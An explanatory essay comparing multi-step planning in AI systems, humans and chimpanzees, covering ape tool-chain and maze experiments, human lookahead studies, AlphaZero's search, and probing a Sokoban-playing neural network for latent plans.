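# Multi-step planning in AI systems compared with humans and chimpanzees

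## What planning is and how it is tested

Multi-step planning means choosing a sequence of actions in advance, based on the outcome the planner expects. People do it when they organise a trip or play chess. Chimpanzees seem to do it when they use one tool to fetch another. AI systems now play games, write software and control robots, all of which take long sequences of actions. Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as planning.

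There is no single answer to how well AI systems match people and chimpanzees at planning, partly because "planning" covers abilities that have little in common. Tecwyn, Thorpe and Chappell (2013), in *A novel test of planning ability*, describe a wide range. At the simple end is grasping an object the right way round, which children do by 19 months and several species of lemur also do. At the complex end is imagining oneself in the future, which some researchers think only humans can do. An AI system may be very good at one kind of planning and poor at another. "Match" is also ambiguous, because a system can get the same results as a person while needing far more practice or using a quite different method.

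### A plan and its parts

Suppose an ape has a stick that is too short to reach a slice of banana. It must first use the short stick to pull in a longer one that is beyond its arm's reach, then use the longer one to reach the banana. In *Sequential Tool Use in Great Apes*, Martin-Ordas, Schumacher and Call (2012) gave this problem to fifteen apes at Leipzig Zoo. A 20 cm stick was to hand, a 55 cm stick was on one platform, and the food was up to 50 cm away on another. The apes had to turn their backs on the food to fetch the long stick.

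The *plan* is the sequence "rake in the long stick, then rake in the banana", if the ape settles on it beforehand. A *world model* is whatever the ape uses to predict what an action will do, such as that 20 cm of stick will touch the other stick but not the banana. It need not be a mental picture, and in a chess program it may be just the rules of the game. *Lookahead* is considering the results of actions several steps before taking them, so an ape with lookahead considers what the long stick will make possible before it picks up the short one. Holding the long stick is a *subgoal*, an intermediate state worth reaching only because it leads to the goal.

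Chimpanzees also open termite mounds with a stout stick and then fish out the termites with a thin one. Opening the mound is, strictly speaking, a subgoal too, but the chimpanzee never has to shift its attention from the food. *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* therefore reserves the term "meta-tool use" for tools that an animal uses on something other than its final goal.

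*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for saying that something plans. It must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them in what it does. The conditions were written for a neural network that solves box-pushing puzzles, but they apply unchanged to the ape. The ape has to come up with the two-stick sequence, see that going straight for the banana would fail, and act as it does because of this. An ape drilled in the same two movements might behave identically without meeting any of the conditions.

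### Why planning is hard

Looking ahead takes a lot of computation because the number of possible sequences multiplies with each step. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues note in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review of the psychological research, that K options at each of N steps give K^N different sequences. With ten options at each step, there are 10,000 sequences of four steps and 100 million of eight. Even 4-in-a-row, a game like tic-tac-toe that psychologists use in the laboratory and that is played on a 4-by-9 board, has about 1.2 × 10^16 positions in which the game is not yet over.

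A good subgoal reduces the number of sequences a planner has to search. If the planner knows a state halfway along the four-step route, it can look for a two-step path to that state and then a two-step path from there to the goal. That makes 2 × 10^2, or 200, sequences instead of 10,000.

*Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) listed planning, alongside search, among the five main problems of getting computers to solve difficult problems. On long tasks, planning with subgoals can greatly reduce the number of sequences to search. A twenty-step task with ten options per step has 10^20 possible sequences. Four well-placed subgoals divide it into five stretches of four steps each, which leaves 5 × 10^4, or 50,000, sequences. Even if a planner first tried a million bad sets of subgoals, at 50,000 sequences each, it would still search about two billion times fewer sequences than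 a planner that tried everything.

This arithmetic slightly overstates how much subgoals help. It assumes that the planner can recognise a good halfway state without first solving the problem, and that how it reaches that state doesn't affect what it can do afterwards. In Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle that Bush and colleagues used, one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so a player can reach a sensible subgoal in a way that makes it impossible to finish. People manage with imperfect shortcuts. The experiments that Kuperwajs and colleagues review suggest that people drop unpromising branches early and break a task into smaller ones.

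### Familiar steps and new means

*Sequential planning* means ordering familiar actions so that each makes the next possible. *Inventive planning* means forming a plan that needs an action, tool or method the planner has never seen used for that purpose. Chess is sequential at the level of single moves, since the rules define them all in advance, though discovering a new kind of sacrifice is arguably inventive. Bending a straight wire into a hook is inventive for someone who has never come across the technique.

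Whether a task tests planning or invention depends on what the planner already knows. In the stick problem, raking in food with a stick is familiar to a zoo ape, but raking in another stick may not be. An ape that has only used sticks on food needs a little invention to put the old action to a new use. When the same ape does it again a week later, it is planning sequentially, or perhaps just repeating what worked. Three of the fifteen Leipzig apes, all orangutans, had already taken part in a study of sequential tool use, so the same apparatus gave them an easier kind of problem than it gave the others. Nobody knows for certain what the others had learned in their enclosures.

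Calling a plan inventive always requires evidence about what the planner had encountered before. This evidence is even harder to get for large AI systems trained on vast amounts of text, and outsiders seldom have it. That text very probably includes accounts of apes using sticks to rake in other sticks, so a system that solves the puzzle in words may only have put known steps in order, or even recalled the answer.

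### Learned planning and engineered search

Some AI systems look ahead because engineers wrote a search program for them. *Learned planning* is planning that a system acquires in training. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that defeated the leading chess, shogi and Go programs in 2017, combines engineered search with learned judgement.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it works. A neural network takes in a position and puts out a probability for each possible move, **p**, together with a number v that estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Around the network runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a program that plays out many imagined continuations. At each point it favours moves that it has rarely tried, that the network rates as probable and that have led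 to good positions so far. How often the search visited each move then gives a new and better set of probabilities, **π**, from which AlphaZero picks its move. AlphaZero trains by playing itself in this way, and after each game the training procedure adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result. The first term pulls the estimate toward what happened in the game. The second pulls the network's move probabilities toward the ones the search arrived at, and the third discourages large weights.

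AlphaZero's judgement about positions therefore came entirely from training, which started from random play. Engineers wrote the code that looks ahead and supplied the rules that serve as its world model, so AlphaZero learned only part of what it uses to plan.

Many newer systems are built on a *language model*, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Before answering, many language models produce *written reasoning*, also called chain of thought, in which they can try out steps. An *agent* is an AI system that acts repeatedly and sees the results of each action before choosing the next. The model runs inside a *harness*, software that gives it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The harness makes it hard to tell how much of the system's performance comes from the model. For example, a model may stick to a plan for hours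 only because the harness shows it the plan again at every step. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) compare crediting the model for the harness's help to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because they were given a calculator. They still recommend testing the system as a whole, since developers often do not disclose its parts and it may not be possible to separate them.

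Language models can also use either engineered or learned planning. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, tried both with a model they had trained on written records of games. In external search, a hand-written tree search uses the model to predict positions and judge moves. In internal search, the model writes out the branches and then its choice as text, without an outside program. It learned to do this by imitating search trees that the researchers had built with help from the chess engine Stockfish, so people still chose the search procedure. A network that learned to plan without being shown a search would be a purer case of learned planning, and the Sokoban network of Bush and colleagues may be one.

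### Telling a plan from a habit

Researchers can't observe a plan directly, so they mostly infer it from behaviour. The alternative explanation is usually some form of habit, in which the animal or system repeats an action that led to a good result in a similar situation. Habits are fast and often work well, but they tend to fail in situations the learner has never met, so good tests create such situations.

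One sign of a plan is success on the first trial. If an ape solves the stick problem at its first attempt, it cannot have learned the sequence from being rewarded for it earlier. Eleven of the fifteen Leipzig apes did so when the task needed two sticks (the published figure of eleven out of twelve leaves out three apes that never solved it). But judging this evidence requires knowing what the ape had experienced before the test. Martin-Ordas and colleagues point out that many earlier studies had trained animals on the separate steps, so getting a stick may have become rewarding in itself, and the animals may have chained the steps together by association alone. The equivalent worry with AI systems is that the training data included the test or something very like it, which is why Burnell and colleagues want private test items.

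Committing to a plan before getting feedback is a more demanding test, because a planner that sees the result of every step can work toward the goal one step at a time. Tecwyn and colleagues built a box to separate the two abilities in orangutans and bonobos. Food rests on one of eight paddles on three levels, and turning the paddle sends the food rolling down toward four exits, three of them blocked. The arrangement changes from trial to trial, and the ape cannot easily undo a wrong turn. In one version, the ape can turn each paddle as the food arrives. In the other, it must set the lower paddles first and release the food last. Most of the apes managed the first version and failed the second. The failures seem to reflect a limit on planning, but Tecwyn and colleagues also suspect that the apes could not resist turning the paddle with the food on it, so failures need to be interpreted as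 carefully as successes. The nearest equivalent for a language model is having to give a complete plan before seeing the result of any step.

Another test of planning is whether behavior adjusts when one part of the situation changes. If the food is removed, an ape with a plan has no reason to fetch sticks, but an ape acting on habit may keep fetching them. The apes in Leipzig almost never poked at the empty food platform, but they pulled in sticks on about half of the trials without food, which is a mixed result at best. Psychologists test people with the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to one particular second choice and occasionally to a different one, after which the player may win money. After a win that followed the rare route, a person who is planning will pick the first choice that normally leads back to the same place, while a person acting on habit will repeat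 their last first choice. People do some of each. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that even this interpretation is disputed, because sophisticated habit learning can look like planning, and planning from wrong assumptions can look like habit.

The same doubt applies to apes and to AI systems. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes Clever Hans, a German horse that tapped out answers to sums. An official study in 1904 found the horse's abilities genuine, but the psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight, because the horse was reading faces. Mitchell argues that AI research needs more control experiments like Pfungst's. She and Martha Lewis gave early GPT models letter puzzles that used a reshuffled alphabet. People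 solved these about as well as the ordinary versions, while the models did substantially worse.

Those models are long out of date, but the method is not. If an AI system's plan might be only a trained pattern, so might an ape's, and anyone who credits the ape with planning on behaviour alone needs a reason not to credit the machine. Researchers can record the brain of a rat pausing at a fork in a maze, and Kuperwajs and colleagues describe activity there that sweeps ahead along the possible paths. Researchers can go further with a neural network by altering what looks like the plan and checking whether the behaviour changes with it.

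### Four meanings of "match"

The plainest meaning is *equal success*, where the AI system solves as many of the same problems under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose giving a large, representative sample of adults the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system, then reporting the share of the adults it outperforms. They consider only what a system achieves, not how it does so. Nobody can do this properly with chimpanzees, because a chimpanzee cannot read the instructions and a language model cannot hold the stick. Describing the stick problem in words also gives away part of the solution, because the description picks out the objects that matter.

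*Equal economy* concerns how much experience and energy a planner used to succeed. AlphaZero needed about 20 million games against itself to reach superhuman chess, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). A person who played ten games every day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. What should count as experience is debatable, because evolution has shaped a human beginner's brain and a language model has already been trained on a large share of what people have written down.

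The computation a system uses for each decision is separate from the computation used to train it. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. The external search of Schultz and colleagues considered roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision, which they describe as comparable to human players. Written reasoning can take much more computation. Mitchell reports that when OpenAI's early reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% on a set of abstract grid puzzles, the estimated computing cost was about $5,000 per puzzle.

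Two planners can also pick the same move through different internal processes, so a shared process is a much stronger claim than equal success. An AI system can meet the three conditions for planning set by Bush and colleagues without planning as a person does. The difference matters for predicting mistakes, because a system that prunes and simplifies the way people do should go wrong where people go wrong, while one that works differently may fail on something a child finds easy.

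AlphaZero does worst on *equal breadth*. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that plays chess cannot play Go. A person who can play both games, even badly, has more breadth as a planner. *A Definition of AGI* includes breadth in its scoring by giving each of ten components of ability a tenth of the total, so that a high score in one cannot hide the absence of another. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Planning is only part of one faculty on their list, but a system's planning ability can also be uneven. For example, it might look twenty moves ahead in a board game and still fail to set aside a tool it will need tomorrow.

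## How chimpanzees and people work through a sequence of known actions

When every action is already familiar, a planner mostly needs to look ahead. Without long training, chimpanzees reliably consider one step beyond the current one, and there is weaker evidence that they can consider two. Human adults can look further ahead, but they often don't.

### Touching numerals in order

Researchers can test whether an animal plans ahead by changing the next step without warning and checking whether its performance drops. In 1999, Dora Biro and Tetsuro Matsuzawa did this with Ai, a chimpanzee they had trained to touch three numerals on a screen in order. On some trials, the second and third numerals swapped places just after Ai touched the first. Völter and Call report in *Younger apes and human children plan their moves in a maze task* that Ai made more errors and responded more slowly on these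 trials. The swap would hardly affect an animal that started looking for the second numeral only after touching the first, so Ai had probably picked the second target before the swap.

Beran, Pate and colleagues (2004), in *Sequential responding and planning in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and rhesus macaques*, ran swap trials with both species, using numerals or coloured squares. They also ran a harder test in which masks covered all the remaining items after the first touch, so the animal had to continue from memory. The animals did better than chance on only one further selection. One of the three chimpanzees remembered two items, but Beran and colleagues concluded that the animals planned only the next selection, not the whole sequence.

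A few months earlier, Kawai (2004) had argued in *Action planning in humans and chimpanzees but not in monkeys* that chimpanzees plan before they respond and then adjust if the items move, while monkeys show no such planning. This fits what Beran and colleagues found in chimpanzees, if one further step counts as a plan, but evidence now contradicts the claim about monkeys. Researchers have found the swap effect in six rhesus macaques, eight capuchin monkeys and, less clearly, two pigeons. Preparing the next movement while finishing the current one seems to be fairly common among animals.

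The mask test doesn't clearly show whether a chimpanzee is planning. Matsuzawa's group reported that five chimpanzees could touch between four and seven hidden items in the right order, far more than Beran's animals managed. But Völter and Call point out that a chimpanzee could do this without planning, by using a kind of mental snapshot and looking up one item at a time. An animal that fails, on the other hand, may have made a plan and forgotten it. According to *The prefrontal cortex*, a 2023 review, chimpanzees can hold about two items in visual working memory (give or take one), compared with about seven in human adults. If that is right, memory alone could explain why Beran's animals didn't get further, though it makes the seven-item result rather surprising.

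### Mazes in which the first move matters

In the numeral tasks, the right first touch never depends on later steps, so an animal can choose it without looking ahead. Völter and Call built a maze in which the right first move can depend on what lies below. A food pellet starts on the top level of an upright box, and the ape pushes it left or right with a finger until it drops through a gap to the next level. The top level has two gaps, and the two lower levels have four each. A partition down the middle of the lower levels keeps the pellet on the side where it first falls. The experimenter blocks some of the gaps with traps. If both gaps on one side of the second level are blocked, the ape must look one level ahead before its first choice. If both gaps on one side of the third level are blocked, it must look two levels ahead.

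Twelve apes at Leipzig Zoo, seven of them chimpanzees, tried each of 24 arrangements of three traps twice, without any training. They got the pellet out on the first attempt 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. The older apes did worse, and some seemed to push the pellet at random, so Völter and Call looked for planning only in the nine apes under twenty. These nine chose the correct side first 65% of the time, against 50% by chance. They did better than chance even when the relevant traps were two levels down.

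However, the correct side always had fewer traps, so an ape could have made the correct first choice every time by avoiding the side with two traps. Völter and Call therefore retested seven of the apes with two traps on each side. Correct first choices fell to 58%, which was still above chance. But when the apes had to look two levels ahead, they no longer beat chance. Individually, only two chimpanzees showed much sign of planning, and one of those results narrowly missed statistical significance. Völter and Call argue that the apes got worse because the extra trap made the open path more complicated, which would mean that they had been tracing the path all along. But apes that had partly relied on counting traps would have got worse too. The evidence that the apes looked one level ahead is therefore decent, but the evidence for two levels comes from the original maze, where they could choose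 correctly by avoiding the side with more traps.

Twelve 4-year-olds and twelve 5-year-olds then tried the three-trap maze, and their first choice was correct 73% of the time. Like the apes with four traps, both age groups beat chance when they had to look one level ahead but not two, and only one 5-year-old reliably managed two. The apes struggled when the pellet had to change direction partway, apparently because they found it hard to stop pushing in the same direction. The children had no trouble with changes of direction, but they did worse when they had to look further ahead. The 5-year-olds' first choices were correct 91% of the time when only the top level mattered, but 60% when the third level did.

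Chimpanzees also did better than monkeys in a larger comparison on computer screens. *Chimpanzees show ability to plan route in computer mazes* (Georgia State University, 2015) describes how chimpanzees, rhesus macaques, capuchin monkeys and children aged 28 to 66 months steered a cursor through 100 different mazes. Each maze had one to three choices, and a wrong choice could be irreversible. Both kinds of monkey did worse than the chimpanzees and had trouble whenever the cursor had to move away from the goal to reach it. However, a maze with three choices doesn't always require three steps of lookahead, since players could finish the easiest ones by always moving toward the goal.

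Long training may help a chimpanzee plan further ahead. In 1968 Rensch and Döhl tested a young chimpanzee called Julia, who used a magnet to pull a metal ring through mazes under a clear panel. Julia learned to spend up to 75 seconds tracing the path to the exit before making the first move. After 2,215 trials, Julia did about as well as biology students who were new to the task. This is perhaps the best evidence that a chimpanzee can trace a long route before moving, although Julia could also have learned how such mazes tend to go over that many trials. Another trained chimpanzee solved about 91% of new finger mazes without making a correction, but only 53% when two routes of different lengths led to the target, because it preferred the shorter one.

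### Longer chains of tools

The apes at Leipzig Zoo also faced longer versions of the stick problem. In one, an ape had to use its 20 cm stick to pull in a 45 cm stick, use that to reach a 55 cm stick further back, and then rake in the banana with the longest stick. Twelve of the fifteen apes eventually solved this three-tool problem, four of them at the first attempt. Martin-Ordas and colleagues then staggered the sticks so that each one could reach only the next longer one, and getting the most distant food took five tools. Again, twelve apes succeeded, four of them at the first attempt. When the food was slightly closer and four tools were enough, nine apes solved the problem at the first attempt.

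If more apes can immediately solve a four-tool problem than a three-tool problem, the number of steps can't be the main difficulty. Practice probably helped, since eleven of the fifteen apes had already done the first experiment. The layout probably helped too. In the three-tool problem, the short stick could reach three others, only one of which was long enough to fetch the longest, so the ape had to choose with a later step in mind. In the staggered layout, each new stick brought just one more within reach. An ape could use five tools in a row without planning five steps ahead, by using each stick to get a longer one until it could reach the banana.

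The apes looked at least one step ahead. They used the 20 cm stick to reach for other sticks first on 22% of trials when it could reach the food, but on about 95% of trials when the food required four or five tools, even though this meant turning away from food they could see. They were also choosier about sticks when longer ones took more work to get.

Julia also faced a set of locked transparent boxes, each needing a particular key, a problem that trading up would not solve. She had to see which key opened one box, find that key inside another locked box, see which key that second box needed, and so on through as many as five boxes. Working backward from the goal like this comes close to planning with subgoals. But Julia had first gone through several stages of training, and Martin-Ordas and colleagues doubt that anyone can say whether she would have succeeded without them.

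### Nut-cracking in the wild

Wild chimpanzees carry out much longer sequences without help from an experimenter. In *Nonadjacent dependencies and sequential structure of chimpanzee action*, Howard-Spink, Hayashi and colleagues (2024) studied videos of eight chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea cracking 303 nuts with stone hammers and anvils. They recorded 8,261 actions, such as "grasp nut" or "place nut". Each adult averaged between 14 and 31 actions per nut.

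The researchers wanted to know how far apart two actions could be and still have a statistical link. They used mutual information, which for actions a given distance apart is

I(X, Y) = S(X) + S(Y) − S(X, Y)

where X stands for the earlier action, Y for the later one, and S for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. If knowing the earlier action is no help in predicting the later one, the mutual information is zero. In a simple chain, where each action depends only on the one before, mutual information falls exponentially with distance. It falls more slowly, following a power law, if short routines fit together into larger ones.

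Some long-distance links are trivial, because a chimpanzee that strikes a nut ten times in a row produces ten related actions. Howard-Spink and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, counting each run of identical actions as one. Three of the six adults still had links over longer distances than simulated chains produced. These links extended to 16 actions in two of the adults and 26 in the third. For five of the eight chimpanzees, the way the links weakened with distance suggested that shorter routines were nested within longer ones.

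That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the same analysis found routines within routines in about 41% of simulated chains that had none. If the eight chimpanzees count as independent cases, five or more would pass by luck about 18% of the time. With the repeated actions left in, seven of the eight passed. That would happen by luck only about 1% of the time, but repeated hammering can distort that version of the test.

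The Max Planck Society, in *Chimps organize behaviors too*, describes the findings as further evidence that chimpanzees plan sequences of actions and then adjust them as they go. This claim goes beyond the data. A statistical link between two actions means only that one helps to predict the other, and planning is just one possible reason. Seeing a nut on an anvil can prompt a chimpanzee to pick up the hammer, no matter how many other things it has done since putting the nut there. A routine practised for years and repeated for each nut could also produce links between actions far apart in the sequence. The absence of such links wouldn't rule out planning either, because a chimpanzee might make a new three-step plan each time. Howard-Spink and colleagues say that observation alone limits what they can claim about how the chimpanzees think. A better test would change something partway through,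 as in the numeral experiments, to see whether the chimpanzee had already prepared for a later step.

Another observation from the wild is harder to explain without some kind of plan. *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning* (Martin-Ordas, 2020) describes chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle in the Republic of Congo that use the two kinds of termite stick on underground nests. They usually arrive with both, and nobody has seen one bring only the stick that opens the nest, which would be useless by itself. This may be a habit by now, but the chimpanzee still prepares for both steps before starting the first.

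### People often don't plan two steps either

Martin-Ordas adapted the termite problem into a test for people. A small bucket holding a reward sat at the bottom of a narrow transparent tube with strong foil over the top. Participants needed a pointed paper stick to pierce the foil and a hooked pipe cleaner to lift the bucket. These two tools lay alongside two useless strips of paper, either in the same room as the tube or in a different one. Participants could take as many tools as they liked, and Martin-Ordas counted how many people took exactly the right two before trying anything.

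Hardly any of the 59 children took the right pair of tools. Even in the best group, the 5-year-olds whose tools were in a different room, only 13% did. Among 30 adults, 67% took the right pair when the tube and tools were in the same room, but only 27% did when they were in different rooms. Martin-Ordas then told a new group of adults that they could choose only once. Of these, 46% took the right pair when the tools were in a different room, and at least 74% did when everything was in view (the published text and table give different figures for the latter). The same warning made no difference to a new group of children.

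Every adult eventually got the reward, as did every 5-year-old in the first experiment, so they were able to work out the solution. Going back for another tool took little effort, and many people seem to have just taken one to see what happened. Martin-Ordas suggests that some adults saved effort by choosing a tool that looked able to both pierce and lift. The scoring was also strict. Of the adults who had to fetch tools from a different room, 13% took all four, which counted as a failure even though it is arguably the safest plan.

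A researcher who saw an ape fetch one tool, fail and go back for the other might well conclude that it hadn't planned. Most adults who had to fetch their tools from a different room did no better by that standard. It is therefore risky to assume that people would pass a planning test without testing them. The result also shows that the goal has to be worth the trouble of planning, for both apes and people.

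### How people keep planning manageable

Psychologists usually model human planning as a search through a tree, in which each branch is a possible action that leads to further branches. The number of possible sequences grows quickly, so people have good reason to save effort. Much of the research that Kuperwajs and colleagues review is about how people avoid searching most of the tree.

People can save a lot of work when planning by *pruning*, or dropping branches that look unpromising. In one experiment, people moved through a network by choosing between two options at each step, and every move won or lost them money. They considered several branches but dropped the unpromising ones. The best routes included a large loss that led to later gains, so anyone who dropped a branch at the first large loss would miss those gains.

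People also limit how far ahead they plan. In another experiment, rows of disks of different sizes scrolled down a touchscreen, and participants traced a path through them to collect the largest. They seemed to plan several steps ahead. When this became too demanding, they preferred to plan fewer steps ahead or update their plan less often rather than judge each step less precisely.

A planner that stops after a few steps still needs some idea of what comes next. In the "plan until habit" model, it looks ahead for a while and then relies on past experience. Roughly, it values a sequence of *k* steps as

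r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k + V(s_k)

where each r is the reward it expects from one step, and V(s_k) is its habitual estimate of how well things usually go from the state it would then have reached. AlphaZero does something similar when its search stops at a position and uses the network's estimate of the result. With *k* at zero, the planner acts purely on habit. The model explains why people plan less deeply when they are short of time, and why they rely more on habit as they get used to a task.

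People use subgoals to simplify the search, and they also seem to simplify the problem itself by leaving out details that don't affect the decision. Imagining future steps still takes time. Brain recordings suggest that people run through them at two speeds, one with gaps of 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps and one that takes about 800 milliseconds per step. At the slower speed, imagining a sequence of ten moves would take about eight seconds. Researchers don't yet know whether the two speeds serve different purposes.

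### How far ahead people look

Studies of children provide some of the clearest figures for human lookahead. In the Tower of Hanoi, players move disks between pegs one at a time to reach a target arrangement. Most 4-year-olds planned one move beyond the current one, and about a third planned none. All 5- and 6-year-olds planned at least one, and most planned two to four. In Völter and Call's maze, children of about five could reliably look only one level ahead, so the measured depth depends on the task as well as the planner.

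Researchers know more about what changes the depth of adults' planning than about exactly how many moves ahead adults plan. The 4-in-a-row studies use a computer model of a player that scores each position by adding up useful patterns of pieces. The model follows the most promising line of play and prunes low-scoring branches. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as a distracted person might. Researchers adjust the model until it predicts a particular person's moves, then use the amount of search it needs as their estimate of how deeply that person plans. By this estimate, experts plan more deeply than beginners, and they overlook fewer patterns. But nobody observes the depth directly, so a different model could give a different number of moves.

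Psychologists have argued for decades about whether expert chess players search further ahead or just recognise more in a position. In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move. He found no difference in how far ahead stronger and weaker players searched, but the stronger players were better at rebuilding a position from memory. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon added scrambled positions and found that players were better at rebuilding legal ones. This suggested that players recognise familiar groups of pieces, which would let an expert find a good move with little search.

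Other experiments suggest that experts do search more. Researchers made players choose moves under time pressure, or while counting backward, to disrupt their search but not their pattern recognition. The experts' play suffered more than the beginners'. One compromise is that beginners become experts by searching better, and experts then become grandmasters by recognising patterns better. A more recent analysis of 12.5 million online games found that players, especially stronger ones, think longer in positions where more calculation would improve their move. Kuperwajs and colleagues say there is still no detailed theory of how people plan a chess move, so popular claims about masters seeing ten moves ahead are hard to check.

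### Do chimpanzees remember the order of events?

A small working memory could be one simple reason chimpanzees look less far ahead than adult humans. A more specific proposal is that animals are bad at remembering the order of events. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) collected 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. The animals often confused a red light followed by a green one with the reverse order, or with two green lights, sometimes after thousands of trials.

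Their explanation is that each event leaves a memory trace that fades. An animal that has just seen green and then red has a strong trace of red and a weaker trace of green, but no separate record of which came first. People seem to keep such a record.

Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023), in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, tested whether four bonobos could learn to tell the order of two colours. A screen showed one colour for a second and then showed either the same colour again or a different one. Some of the bonobos had to press the left button when yellow followed blue, and the right button after any other sequence. None of the four had learned to tell the order after more than 2,000 trials. Five university students learned almost immediately.

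A planner with this sort of memory would find it hard to learn from experience that order matters, and perhaps hard to keep the steps of an imagined sequence in order. But Lind and colleagues apply their proposal only to events that an animal perceives one after another, which leaves out tool use and the numeral tasks, in which all the items appear together. An animal can also chain actions by association without remembering the series as a whole. A poor memory for order wouldn't stop a chimpanzee from cracking nuts, but it could make planning much harder when the steps aren't in front of the animal.

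There is some evidence against the proposal. Captive chimpanzees have detected links between separated items in series of sounds and images, although the bonobos in *Non-adjacent dependency processing (or lack thereof) in bonobos* showed no sign of doing so with sounds. In *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025) argue that the colour tests are unfair because the order of the colours has no meaning. An animal may be able to remember the order without realising that it matters.

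In one task, the order of events had a physical effect. An experimenter dropped two things into an opaque tube, one after the other. If a ball of paper towel went in first, it stopped food dropped in second from falling through. In any other sequence, the tube held no food the chimpanzee could get, and the chimpanzee did better to point to a box with a smaller reward. In one version, the experimenter then tipped out the tube, so the cause was plain. In the other, the food came from a separate box, and its connection with the tube was arbitrary.

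People did much better in the physical version than in the arbitrary one. Adults chose correctly 81% of the time in the physical version and 69% in the arbitrary one, while children chose correctly 78% and 52% of the time. Children did equally well in both versions only at age 11. If a meaningless order makes the task this much harder for people, some of the failures by animals probably aren't failures of memory.

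There is much less evidence from chimpanzees. Three completed the 300 planned trials of the physical version without reaching the target score, though one of them, Masindi, reached it after 324 trials. No chimpanzee completed the arbitrary version, so it is unknown whether the physical one helped. Reindl and colleagues compare Masindi with the bonobos, but the bonobos were a different species doing a different task. The researchers accept that a large gap remains between chimpanzees and people, and argue only that earlier tests exaggerated it.

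In *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) reply that a single success after hundreds of trials is what they would expect from an animal with a poor memory for order. Masindi may have learned to use the difference in strength between two fading memory traces. They suggest comparing how hard it is to tell towel-then-food from three alternatives: towel alone, food-then-towel and food alone. If animals have only fading traces, these comparisons should get harder in that order, because food is the last and freshest trace in the original sequence. An animal that remembers the order itself should find all three about equally easy.

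## Planning inside a neural network, without written steps

Researchers have looked inside neural networks as they choose what to do and found that some learn to look ahead without a search program or written steps. This is called *latent planning*. The clearest cases are small networks that solve puzzles or play chess. Language models do it too, but in published tests they usually plan only a few words or steps ahead.

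### Reading out a plan and changing it

A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. These intermediate numbers are the network's *activations*. If a network has already selected something to do later, its current activations should contain some trace of it.

Researchers look for the trace with a *probe*, a small classifier that they train to predict a future action from the current activations. The simplest kind gives each possible answer k a score

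l_k = w_kᵀ g

where g is a list of activations and w_k is a list of weights that the probe has learned for that answer. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. A powerful probe might work out the future action by itself, so researchers keep probes simple. They also train the same kind of probe on something that can't contain a plan, such as the raw board or a network with random weights, and check that it does much worse.

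Even a good probe shows only that a network contains the information. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, but the model needs no planning to produce them. Networks also contain information that they never use.

Even when an agent's future position can be predicted from its activations, it can be hard to tell whether the agent planned its route. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find food and water on a large grid while avoiding predators. From an agent's activations, they could predict its position 50 to 100 steps later better than chance. The agents also preferred to revisit food patches where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators. But the researchers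 had also trained these agents to report their current position, and when they left out that extra task, the predictions were no better than chance. An agent that tracks its position and tends to revisit the same places would be predictable even if it never planned a route. To tell the difference, researchers would have to change the position signal and see whether the agent went somewhere else.

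In an experiment called an *intervention*, researchers can set some of a network's activations to zero, replace them with activations from a different input, or add a pattern that represents a different plan. If the network then behaves as expected under the altered plan, the plan was helping to control its behaviour.

### The Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues used a version of Sokoban in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Their agent learned by trial and error over 250 million moves. Researchers call it *model-free* because nobody gave it a world model or a search program. Its network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid, so Bush and colleagues could look for a plan one square at a time.

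The researchers trained probes to predict two things about each square: whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction, and whether the agent would push a box off it, and which way. Each prediction has five possible values: the four directions and "never". A probe has only 160 weights (32 numbers per square times five values), so it has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the raw board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the grid, the arrows mostly formed paths from the boxes to the targets, with an occasional gap.

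The researchers could also use the arrows to watch the plan form. Some paths of arrows started beside a box and extended forward, while others started beside a target and extended backward toward a box. The network often extended several paths at once. Searching from both ends saves work for the same reason that a halfway subgoal does.

The network also revised its plans. In one level, it first planned a shorter route for a box, which turned out to be impossible, then replaced it with a longer route that worked. In another, it changed the planned target for a box. Bush and colleagues picked out these individual examples, so the evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker than the evidence that it has them.

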